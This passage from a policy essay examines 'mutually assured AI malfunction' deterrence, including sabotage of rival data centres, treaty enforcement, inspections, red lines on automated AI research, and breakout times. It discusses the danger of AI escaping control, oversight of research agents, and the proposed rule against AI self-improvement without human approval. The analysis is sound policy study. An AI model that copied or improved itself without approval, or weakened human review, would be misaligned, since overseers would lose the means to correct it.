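A treaty, unlike a doctrine, could make some acts of sabotage lawful. States can consent in advance to measures on their own territory, as they do when they admit weapons inspectors. A training run that exceeded a treaty limit would also be a breach, and other parties could respond with countermeasures short of force. Hendrycks and colleagues have a version of this in mind when they list "joint off-switches" as the multilateral counterpart of sabotage. If the United States and China had both agreed to install a device that could shut down a data center, using it as agreed would not be an attack.

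The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lies between the two forms of enforcement.

| | Sabotage under MAIM | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Enforcement by joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Each state for itself | The parties | The parties |
| Who decides that someone has broken it | Each state | Each state, with review afterward | A common body |
| Who may act | Any state able to | Any member, normally after milder measures | Members that the body authorizes |
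| Main danger | An attack based on a mistake or a pretext | An attack under a disputed reading of the rules | No response when a powerful member blocks it |

Cyprus is a troubling precedent for treaties that leave enforcement to individual members. Under the Treaty of Guarantee of 1960, Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore the island's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. In July 1974 Greek officers backed a coup there, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. The coup was a real breach, but it collapsed within days, and in August Turkish forces advanced again and took more than a third of the island, where they remain. The treaty allowed action only to restore the previous order, but no one with the power to enforce that limit did so.

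Requiring joint authorization can result in no action at all. The African Union's founding treaty lets its assembly of leaders authorize intervention in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. When violence spread in Burundi in 2015, the union's security council approved a force of 5,000 troops. Burundi refused to admit them, and the assembly declined to send them without its consent. The vetoes that Scher and colleagues give the United States and China would create the same problem if every response needed the treaty council's approval. The defenders of MAIM have a serious point when they argue that a treaty without the threat of force would not survive such a deadlock.

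A treaty could turn unilateral enforcement into authorized enforcement, but states would have to stop claiming a right to sabotage any project that threatens them. Otherwise a rival could comply fully with the agreed limits and still be attacked. Members would instead promise not to sabotage projects that stay within the limits and remain open to inspection. This promise resembles the pledges not to attack that Mazarr proposes, except that a member that cheated would lose its protection. Each state would keep its right of self-defense under Article 51, but could no longer invoke it merely because a powerful AI project exists.

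Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. If the pressure that Hendrycks and Khoja would put on reluctant states included the threat of missile strikes, a government that later wanted to leave the treaty could argue that it had never been valid. A court might never hear the case, but the argument would help the government justify leaving to its public and allies. The rule does not clearly cover pressure short of force, so the treaty would be safer from this challenge if the stand-off had gone no further than spying and minor cyber sabotage.

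Consent also covers only the states that give it. A treaty between the United States and China could authorize each to shut down the other's illegal projects, but not a project in a country that had refused to sign. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows members to use force against nonmembers, but they would still need the Security Council's approval or a genuine claim of self-defense, as they would without a treaty. Agreement between the United States and China would remove two possible vetoes in the Council, though Russia, Britain or France could still block approval.

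## Whether the threat rewards hiding AI projects

The threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to bury their data centers, scatter AI work among small sites or disguise it as something else, because saboteurs need to know where a project is. But a promise to spare projects that stay within agreed limits is useful only if rivals can see the projects. A treaty would probably begin with each side listing its sites, and a government that distrusted its rival would worry that the rival would use the list to choose targets.

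Secrecy is a bigger problem for MAIM than for some of the alternatives. Mazarr approvingly quotes a warning that threats of disruption risk "encouraging secrecy", yet he recommends that the United States conceal and disperse its AI infrastructure. His plan can work despite this secrecy because neither side has to judge when the other's project has become dangerous enough to attack. Under MAIM, both governments have to make that judgment, at first from espionage and later from inspections.

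### What rivals can observe

Arnold, a political scientist who has written several books about government secrecy, thinks MAIM could work but doubts that rivals can yet observe each other well enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put most weight on monitoring compute, chips and data centers. Arnold argues, among other things, that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much, and these leave few outward signs.

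His example is DeepSeek-R1, which cost its Chinese developers much less than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Training R1 still took a sizable cluster and more computation than MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Observers could therefore have known that DeepSeek was training something, but they could not have judged from the size of its cluster how good the result would be.

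Arnold also thinks the United States would see less of China's AI work than China would see of America's. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, many of them at several sites, and their security is poor. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because they work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. They publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but a company can publish one model and keep a better one to itself. If Arnold is right, the United States would have to guess more often than China. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a dash toward superintelligence, or miss a real breakthrough.

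Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to also play down its progress through disinformation, and calls this rational even though it would destabilize the stand-off. The disinformation would harm the state's own interests later, because a government that has spent years understating its progress will find it hard to convince anyone that a harmless project is harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the reply they gave Rehman and colleagues, that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. This works well against his point about algorithms and has some force against his point about secrecy, since a state that believed the winner would dominate the world would guard its work anyway. But today's companies also have strong reasons to advertise their work. In the Perry World House volume, Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will stay fairly public as long as private companies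 lead the field, although they warn that a visible commercial industry could conceal military work. A standing threat of sabotage would discourage that openness, because a company that announced a breakthrough would also show a foreign government when to attack.

### Inspections and target lists

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states often refuse inspections even when both sides would gain from an agreement. Inspections have to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that they give the inspecting side too large a military advantage. An inspector who visits a base to check for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much, no deal is possible.

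They express this in a model with two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other watches. If the state that might arm admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, G is what the state would gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the benefit both states get from avoiding an arms race or a war. The cheater loses S if its effort succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the effort fails but the rival detects it. The rival detects a failed effort with probability τ, which depends on spies and satellites unless the state admits inspectors. Inspectors raise τ, but they also improve the rival's prospects in a conflict, and if those prospects improve too much, the rival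 will break the deal and attack.

The model fits MAIM closely because it lets the watching state use limited strikes to stop the other state's program. AI is a hard case in this model because, if superintelligence would bring dominance, G is enormous and only a high chance of detection can keep the temptation down. A state would therefore have to be very open with a rival that had publicly reserved the right to sabotage what it found.

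Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. It believed that the United States would exploit them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and its obstruction kept alive the suspicion that it was still building banned weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.
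- Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weak, while Britain resisted them because they might expose its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited the construction of battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count without inspections.
- During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The two accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought the risk was small.

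Outsiders can see a large data center under construction, as they could a battleship, and estimate how much power it uses, so states might agree to limit its size without revealing much. They cannot tell from outside whether the machines are running a chatbot or an intelligence recursion, and checking would require much closer access.

Defenders of MAIM could reply that inspections would reveal little that matters to a saboteur. If a rival already knows where every large data center is and could already disable it, the rival would learn nothing new from a list of sites. This reply works as long as AI projects are too big to hide.

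### How well a project could hide

For now, the drawbacks of hiding or protecting AI projects are mostly large enough to discourage it. Delaney agrees with MAIM's defenders that compute is very centralized and that a country that stopped to protect its projects might let its rival catch up. Karl Mueller adds in his Perry World House chapter that the drawbacks look worse the more a state values getting to AGI first. A state would also need separate measures to armor buildings, secure software and protect employees from bribery or assassination.

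Dispersing an AI project would be cheaper than burying it if developers could train a model across many ordinary sites. This is hard with conventional training because the chips share their results after every small step, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site take many steps before the sites combine their results, but they make training somewhat less efficient.

Developers have used both approaches. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to train models together. These are huge, well-known buildings connected by dedicated fiber, so linking them eases local electricity shortages but doesn't hide anything. The start-up Prime Intellect, by contrast, trained a small model in late 2024 on machines scattered over three continents.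 By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Companies disclose little about how they divide their training runs, so outsiders can only estimate how much further the scattered approach had come by 2026.

A government could try to hide a large run by dividing it among many sites. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, in 100 days would take roughly 35,000 H100 chips running at a third of full speed. If the chips were divided among 20 sites, each site would have 1,750 chips and draw two or three megawatts, which is normal for a commercial data center. No single site would stand out in a satellite photograph. However, the government would still have to acquire the chips without attracting attention and get the sites to work together efficiently over long distances. Acquiring the chips would be easier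 for a country that made its own.

Intelligence recursion may be easier to disperse than training. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so a developer could run thousands of AI researchers in many places without fast links between them. Their bigger experiments would still need large clusters, but part of the activity that MAIM's defenders most want to watch could take place in ordinary buildings.

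### The price of staying exposed

The defenders would rather have states agree to remain exposed to sabotage than rely on AI projects being hard to hide. Anyone with satellite images could easily check that states had followed the advice to build data centers far from cities. It would be harder to check that they had refrained from drastic hardening. Excavation is visible from above, but a company can greatly improve its computer security without any outward sign.

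Mueller warned in his Perry World House chapter that a state must give up some protection to stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. He doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China even if it tried, because the industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs to several private companies. He also mentions that putting valuable assets near civilians is an old way to make a threat to retaliate more believable, because attacking those assets then looks more likely to escalate. Moving data centers to the desert gives up that protection. An attack there would kill fewer people, so a rival might be more willing to carry one out.

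Mueller and the defenders of sabotage-based deterrence disagree about whether a rival would see hardening AI facilities as hostile. Mueller considers most protective measures unthreatening because they add little offensive power. Hendrycks and Khoja treat them as a sign of hostility when the state also refuses talks and transparency. The two sides differ because they make different assumptions about what the rival fears. If it fears an ordinary military attack, a reinforced data center is no more alarming than a bomb shelter. But if it fears the AI itself, protecting the data center removes the rival's last means of stopping the danger.

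Leaving projects open to rival spying also makes theft easier. Delaney suggests that governments preferring MAIM to a race should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects. Spies with that much access can often copy things too, and Arnold warns that little separates monitoring a rival's progress from stealing its secrets.

Theft might reassure the country that was behind, but it would not reduce the danger that AI escapes human control. It might increase that danger, since a second government would be running a powerful system that it had not built and might not understand. Theft could also undermine a later treaty, because limits on new training would not remove a model that someone has already copied.

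The defenders advise security that stops terrorists and disloyal insiders but not a superpower. This is also hard to achieve, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit the same disloyal employee that a criminal group would, and model weights that one government steals may then leak from it.

### When it pays to declare a project

In an example with illustrative numbers, a government has an AI project worth 100 to it. The government loses 10 by hiding the project, and its rivals still find and destroy it a quarter of the time. The expected value of hiding is 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65. If the government declares the project instead, it avoids the loss of 10 but faces some risk of sabotage. Declaring is better only if that risk is below 35 percent.

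Declaring an AI project is generally better than hiding it when the risk to a declared project is lower than the sum of the chance that rivals find a hidden one and the cost of hiding it as a share of the project's value. Defenders argue that the chance of discovery and the cost of hiding are both high, because huge, hot data centers are easy to find and expensive to protect. Cheap dispersal would lower both.

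| Illustrative case | Chance that rivals find and destroy a hidden project | Cost of hiding | Value of hiding | Declaring is better if the risk of sabotage is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 10 | 65 | 35% |
| Very large data centers | 50% | 20 | 30 | 70% |
| Many small sites | 10% | 5 | 85 | 15% |

Treaty limits make the condition stricter. Suppose the agreement bans the most ambitious work, so a declared project is worth only 70, while a hidden project that ignores the limits is still worth 100. Hiding yields 65 in the original example, so the government will declare its project only if the risk of sabotage to a declared project is below about 7 percent. If better intelligence allowed rivals to find half of all hidden projects, hiding would yield 40, and that threshold would rise to about 43 percent.

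Declared sites must therefore be safe from attack unless their owner crosses an agreed line. MAIM does not offer this protection while each state decides for itself when to strike. India and Pakistan would have little reason to exchange their lists of nuclear installations if either claimed a right to bomb whatever alarmed it.

Sparing declared sites from sabotage would also tempt states to declare a harmless project and run a dangerous one elsewhere. The threat of sabotage would still be useful against the hidden project, and if states reserved it for undeclared work and clear violations, it would make openness more attractive.

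### Iraq after the bombing of Osirak

Israel's attack on Osirak in 1981 is the best-documented case of a state bombing a declared and inspected site. On June 7, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of two reactors that France was supplying to Iraq before it began operating. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously, and international inspectors had arranged to visit every two to four weeks.

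Iraq responded to the bombing of its Osirak reactor by building in secret. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that Saddam Hussein freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom the regime had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Officers from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities. On Jafar's advice, Iraq also stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while weapons work continued elsewhere.

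According to The Independent (2021), a State Department assessment from August 1981 concluded that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually acquiring nuclear weapons.

Historians disagree about whether the strike was worthwhile. Jeremy Tamsett, who makes the best-argued defense of it, says it forced Iraq to give up plutonium from the reactor and enrich uranium instead, which proved so difficult that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Osirak was a poor route to a bomb. Estimates of its potential output ran from one to eight kilograms of plutonium a year, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about five. Diverting enough for one weapon would have required moving radioactive rods about 1,200 times in front of foreign technicians, and France could have cut off the fuel. Enrichment was slow, but nobody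 was watching it. In 1990 Jafar expected to have the centrifuges for a first bomb's worth of uranium by 1993 or 1994.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path, as Tamsett says. It also found that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, and that within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. According to USC Dornsife, the study calls Iraq's earlier pursuit of a nuclear weapon "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter dates Iraq's ambition to build a weapon earlier, citing Saddam's order to his scientists in December 1979 to build one. In both accounts, Iraq tried harder, and in secret, after the attack. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the strike as an example of what the political scientist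 Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

Iraq had other reasons for secrecy besides the bombing. It was at war with Iran, which had raided the site in 1980, and it believed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Reiter also reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a French factory in April 1979, and Iraq kept building at the same declared site. This somewhat supports the MAIM defenders' preference for mild, covert steps, although Iraq depended on France for the reactor and could hardly have moved it to a hidden site.

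AI companies would find it harder to repeat what Iraq did. Iraq had ten years and no close competitor, whereas a country that spent even two years moving its AI industry into hiding might lose the race. But Iraq had to import or secretly produce unusual materials, while a dispersed AI project would use the same chips and buildings as an ordinary cloud company.

*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, warns that bombing a nuclear program can create a false sense of security and drive the program underground. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but discovered the extent of its secret program only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

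## Whether the threat gives rivals a clear limit to agree on

Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear program, but they knew what to look for. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that hides either one is plainly cheating. Negotiators who want to limit AI would first have to agree on what counts as cheating. The most specific answer from MAIM's defenders is intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. Under a treaty based on that answer, two hostile governments would have to recognize a recursion and agree that it was happening.

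### Why some limits are easier to agree on

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they had no way to contact. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only special merit of either choice was that each person could expect the other to think of it too. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

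He thought that enemies limit their wars in much the same way. Germany and the Western Allies kept poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, largely by tacit agreement. "No gas" is a limit everyone understands, whereas "some gas" starts arguments about how much, where and against whom. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) groups the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines together because each rules out a risk as intolerable instead of managing it. Thresholds for AI, by contrast, remain "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". They mostly describe in words what a dangerous system could do, so rivals can still argue about whether a particular system can do it.

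The 1963 nuclear test ban shows how a focal point can help rivals agree on a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground ones. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. Together with Britain, they banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from far away. Both sides kept developing warheads through underground tests, so the ban did not stop the arms race, but it was nearly always obvious whether a test was legal.

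A treaty limit has to be easy to check as well as precise. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the administration's estimates were too high. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better measurements.

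### Recursion as the limit

Like "no gas", a ban on intelligence recursion needs no numerical threshold, because fully autonomous research lies at the end of a scale. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid drawing the line at AGI because AI abilities develop unevenly and there is no clear point at which AGI is reached. They note that in 2024, AI models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

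MIRI argues that a red line can work for deterrence only if a rival cannot get what it wants without crossing it, the deterrer can see the rival cross it, and the two can communicate clearly about where it is. It thinks recursion does badly on all three. Waiting until a rival deploys AI systems capable of recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A country might use AI to write software, which everyone permits, and soon afterward have a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

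Governments might have little time to respond, even by the defenders' own illustration. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a government that took three months to notice the recursion and respond would have allowed two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress.

A recursion might also look much like the work that came before it, with the same models running in the same buildings and people intervening less often. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that could speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies did keep these models internal, outsiders would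 lose even the evidence they get from trying a published model.

MIRI considers drawing the line earlier, at building a model capable of automated AI research rather than at running one, and finds other problems. Developers improve many abilities at once, so a company trying to build the best programming assistant would probably also improve its model's ability to do AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also improve a finished model considerably with further training or better software around it, so a model that passed inspection might be over the line a few months later. A foreign government would face all this uncertainty and would have to rely on spies to learn what the developers themselves believed.

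Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided over red lines for it. One problem was how to specify the line. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete the line, the less it has to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion. Another participant worried about drawing the line too early, which would block useful work, or too late for it to be of any use. A third, at a leading AI company, expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Supporters of red lines raised difficulties too. The participants were volunteers from 182 invitations, so we can't infer from their views what AI researchers in general think.

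At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, scientists from China and the West agreed on a statement of one limit, which Field and colleagues quote: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." Approval is easier to define than autonomy, since a person either gave it or did not. But a company could comply by having someone approve the entire process of recursive self-improvement in advance.

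### Advancing in slices

Schelling joked in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and dips in its feet, then stands up, then wades a little. Each step is too small to punish, and eventually the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

MIRI expects AI research to be automated gradually, with each new model taking over a little more of the work. A government watching from abroad might never see a change big enough to justify an attack. Delaney, who calls the recursion line "fuzzy and continuous", adds that a country could also enlarge its data centers and training runs gradually.

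Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes a company's research 10 percent faster each month. After two years the research is nearly ten times as fast, since 1.1²⁴ is about 9.8. A rival that would have responded to a sudden tenfold jump has instead seen 24 small increases, each much like the last.

A state can respond to each of a rival's small steps with a small disruption, so it doesn't need to find a single step that justifies a missile strike. The defenders' escalation ladder allows for this. But the state would have to keep this up for years, against companies that saw each step as ordinary business, and it would have to be fairly sure each time that the step had really happened.

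### The case for ambiguous lines

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics demand too much precision. But Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate that a recursion would take months to years is as much a guess as MIRI's estimate of days to weeks, and a government planning for its survival could not safely assume the slower one. As a fallback, they argue that if recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections that MAIM encourages would help states commit to earlier lines with more margin for error.

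They also argue that deterrence often works without an exact line. The United States has not said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before NATO shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would not respond.

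The power grid is an easier case than AI in one respect, because a blackout is a distinct event that everyone notices, and only the size that would trigger retaliation is vague. That vagueness hasn't stopped rivals from preparing attacks. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt their services in a crisis. Deterrence may well have prevented an attack, but it did not prevent the steps toward one, and in AI development the steps are the main concern.

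Hendrycks and Khoja say that if words fail, early responses will show a rival where the line is. Events in September 2025 suggest that this works, within limits. When NATO aircraft shot down Russian drones over Poland, Moscow learned something about how NATO would respond to drones, but not how it would respond to fighters. Nine days later, three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out without firing. Similarly, a company whose training run mysteriously failed would not know whether its rival objected to the run's size, its method or the lack of human supervision.

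### What a treaty needs that a threat does not

Ambiguity helps a threat by making the other side cautious. If China does not know how much automation the United States will tolerate, it may stop well short of the limit. But under a treaty, a government that has given something up wants to know exactly what it may still do, and its companies will want to do all of it. The government also has to turn its promise into rules for those companies, whose lawyers will ask what "fully autonomous" means.

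The larger problem is that a breach may entitle the other side to retaliate, withdraw or, under a treaty enforced by sabotage, disable a data center. If the two governments can honestly disagree about whether a breach occurred, each can believe that it has complied and the other has cheated.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that ordinary law works well with vague words such as "reasonable", and that tax law, which mostly avoids them, is particularly fragile. They are right that people tend to respond to exact rules by arranging their affairs to fall just outside them. But vague laws work because a court decides what they mean and the losing side usually has to accept its decision, and the United States and China have no such court for disputes between them.

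The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model for MAIM, shows the danger of vague terms and a partial remedy. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of space-based lasers and similar new technology, which earlier administrations and the Soviet government had understood it to forbid. The treaty also had a joint commission for questions of compliance, which in 1978 had agreed on what counted as testing a system against missiles. A treaty can therefore contain some vague terms if the parties keep talking and want it to survive.

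The defenders seem to accept much of this. Hendrycks and Khoja treat ambiguous red lines as a starting point, to be clarified by governments through continuing dialogue, and say that finer restrictions require transparency and verification first. On this account, the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to look for a clear limit but does not provide one.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

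The argument about gradual automation now has some evidence. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work measured had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

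Anthropic is not an independent judge of this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could make later figures easier to trust.

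In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and Ghaffary reports that it published an update early that month on its effort to automate research. This goal describes the kind of work OpenAI's system should be able to do, while Anthropic's figure measures the share of Anthropic's work done at a certain level of independence, so comparing them doesn't show which company is closer to a recursion. Neither company claims full autonomy.

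Anthropic's figures support MIRI's view that automation comes by degrees. Hendrycks's example of a red line was a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. By August, according to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. It already had the fleet, so the red line now depends on whether the research is "fully" automated. That depends on human supervision, which is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. Employees also supervise agents by assigning work and checking results. But if the number of reviewers fell slowly toward zero, it would be hard to say in which week the recursion began.

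This large change also took only six months. The first SALT negotiations took five times as long, so diplomats who started from a description of current AI research might find it out of date before they finished.

A limit based on test scores could become obsolete just as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research results from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later, after which it could no longer distinguish a capable system from a dangerous one.

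### Other places to draw the line

Governments could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computation used in a training run, the size of a data center or the number of advanced chips a country owns. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, relies on such limits. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Candidate line | Clarity | Visibility from outside | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
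| Intelligence recursion | Poor, since "fully autonomous" is open to argument | Poor | Very close |
| Score on a capability test | Good until AI masters the test | Poor without access to the model | Close, though later improvements can change the score |
| Size of a training run | Good | Fair for huge runs, poor for small ones | Moderate, since better algorithms achieve more with less |
| Size of a data center | Good | Good | Distant, since chatbots and cloud services need large sites too |
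| Number of chips in a country | Good | Fair where sellers keep records, poor for smuggled or domestic chips | Most distant |

The limits that are easiest to check from outside are generally the furthest from what rivals fear. The 1963 test ban had the same weakness and rivals still agreed to it, so this need not rule such limits out. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, also provide some support for counting chips. They report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computation that went into AI models and the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and they want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Their main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, but the same records would help two great powers count each other's chips.

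The correlation is weaker support for a lasting limit than it appears, because it describes models that developers built with the methods of their time, and a fixed limit allows more capable systems as methods improve. DeepSeek-R1 surprised Washington for this reason. Barnett and Scher add that a large training run would be relatively easy to notice and sabotage, whereas a small amount of further training on an existing model could go unnoticed.

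They suggest judging a line by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to move secretly from what the rules permit to something dangerous. Rivals have to detect and stop the attempt within that time. If detection takes three months and a response takes two, a breakout time of six months is just long enough. If better algorithms cut it to four, the line would be useless. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships in the 1920s.

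AI that can do research makes this much harder. Barnett and Scher warn that, with such systems, breakout times may be very short even for a country with limited compute, and governments might have to delete the systems and return to weaker ones. Deleting a file is much harder to prove than scrapping a battleship, because a copy takes up almost no space. A limit on chips or data centers would therefore provide much more warning if governments agreed on it before AI could do most AI research. By Anthropic's measure, its AI already led a quarter of that work in August 2026.

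## Whether threats can turn into agreed inspection

Two governments that agreed on a limit, even one as simple as a cap on chips, would still have to verify each other's compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to allow inspections, because a state that fears an attack has a reason to show that its data centers are harmless.

### The circularity objection

In its April 2025 essay, MIRI argued that this reasoning goes in a circle:

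1. A state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project if the rival begins an intelligence recursion.
2. It can carry out the threat at the right time only if it can tell that a recursion has begun.
3. It can tell only if it can see inside the rival's data centers.
4. The rival will let it see inside only if the rival already fears the threat.

MIRI found one way a state could use threats to obtain inspections. The state could threaten things it can find without inspectors, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, unless it is allowed to inspect. MIRI thought this would be unprecedented and noted that governments have good reason to resist blackmail. It also said that anyone who gained access this way would have to be very suspicious of what they were shown.

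A less drastic option is to tie the threat to something the state can already observe. Satellites can find a large data center, shipping records can indicate roughly how many chips it holds, and a spy might learn how far people still direct the research. This evidence doesn't prove that a recursion is under way, but it is enough to choose which sites to ask to visit. The state can then threaten any large site whose owner refuses a visit, and a refusal is easy to see. This fits the order that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, with espionage first and inspection later.

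Harmless sites may also refuse inspection. Suppose one in ten suspicious sites hides a forbidden project, and all of those refuse a visit. If 30 percent of the harmless sites also refuse, to protect commercial or military secrets, then out of 100 suspicious sites, 10 dangerous ones and 27 harmless ones will refuse. Nearly three-quarters of the refusals would then come from harmless sites. If visits revealed so few secrets that only 5 percent of harmless sites refused, more than two-thirds of the refusals would come from dangerous ones, and a threat against refusers would make much more sense.

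So the circle can be broken, at least for sites large enough to detect, but having a discreet inspection method beforehand helps a great deal. Engineers can develop one, such as the AI inspector that reports a single bit, without anyone making threats. The defenders expect threats to create demand for such tools, and they may be right, but making threats before the tools exist would still be risky.

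### The assurance dilemma

A well-timed threat can also fail because the target expects to suffer whatever it does. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma. A coercing state must convince its target that it will be harmed if it defies the threat and spared if it complies. Steps that make the threat more convincing tend to make the promise to spare the target less convincing. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his later book, Pauly writes that pain must be "conditional upon the behavior of the target". The book covers efforts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of the book, strong states get their way only about a third of the time.

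Iraq in the 1990s shows the problem. The UN had imposed sanctions and demanded that Iraq give up its banned weapons. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted to lift the sanctions if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam Hussein could conclude that the pressure would continue for as long as he was in power, even if Iraq complied.

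The arithmetic is simple. A state complies if

(r − c) × L > G

where r is the chance that its rival sabotages it if it races, c is the chance of sabotage if it complies, L is the loss that sabotage would cause and G is what it gains by racing. The table uses made-up numbers, with a loss of 100 and a gain of 30.

| Threat and promise | Chance of sabotage if it races | Chance of sabotage if it complies | Loss avoided by complying | Better choice |
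|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate threat, reliable promise | 50% | 10% | 40 | Comply |
| Strong threat, reliable promise | 80% | 10% | 70 | Comply |
| Strong threat, unreliable promise | 80% | 60% | 20 | Race |

MAIM is prone to the problem in the bottom row. To make its threat believable, a government would get hidden access to its rival's data centers, prepare attacks and perhaps carry out a few small ones to show resolve. That access works just as well against a project that obeys every limit, and a rival that discovered the access could not tell whether the intruder meant to use it only after a violation. Because much of the sabotage would be covert, a state that complied and then had a training run fail for unknown reasons might decide that it had gained nothing by complying.

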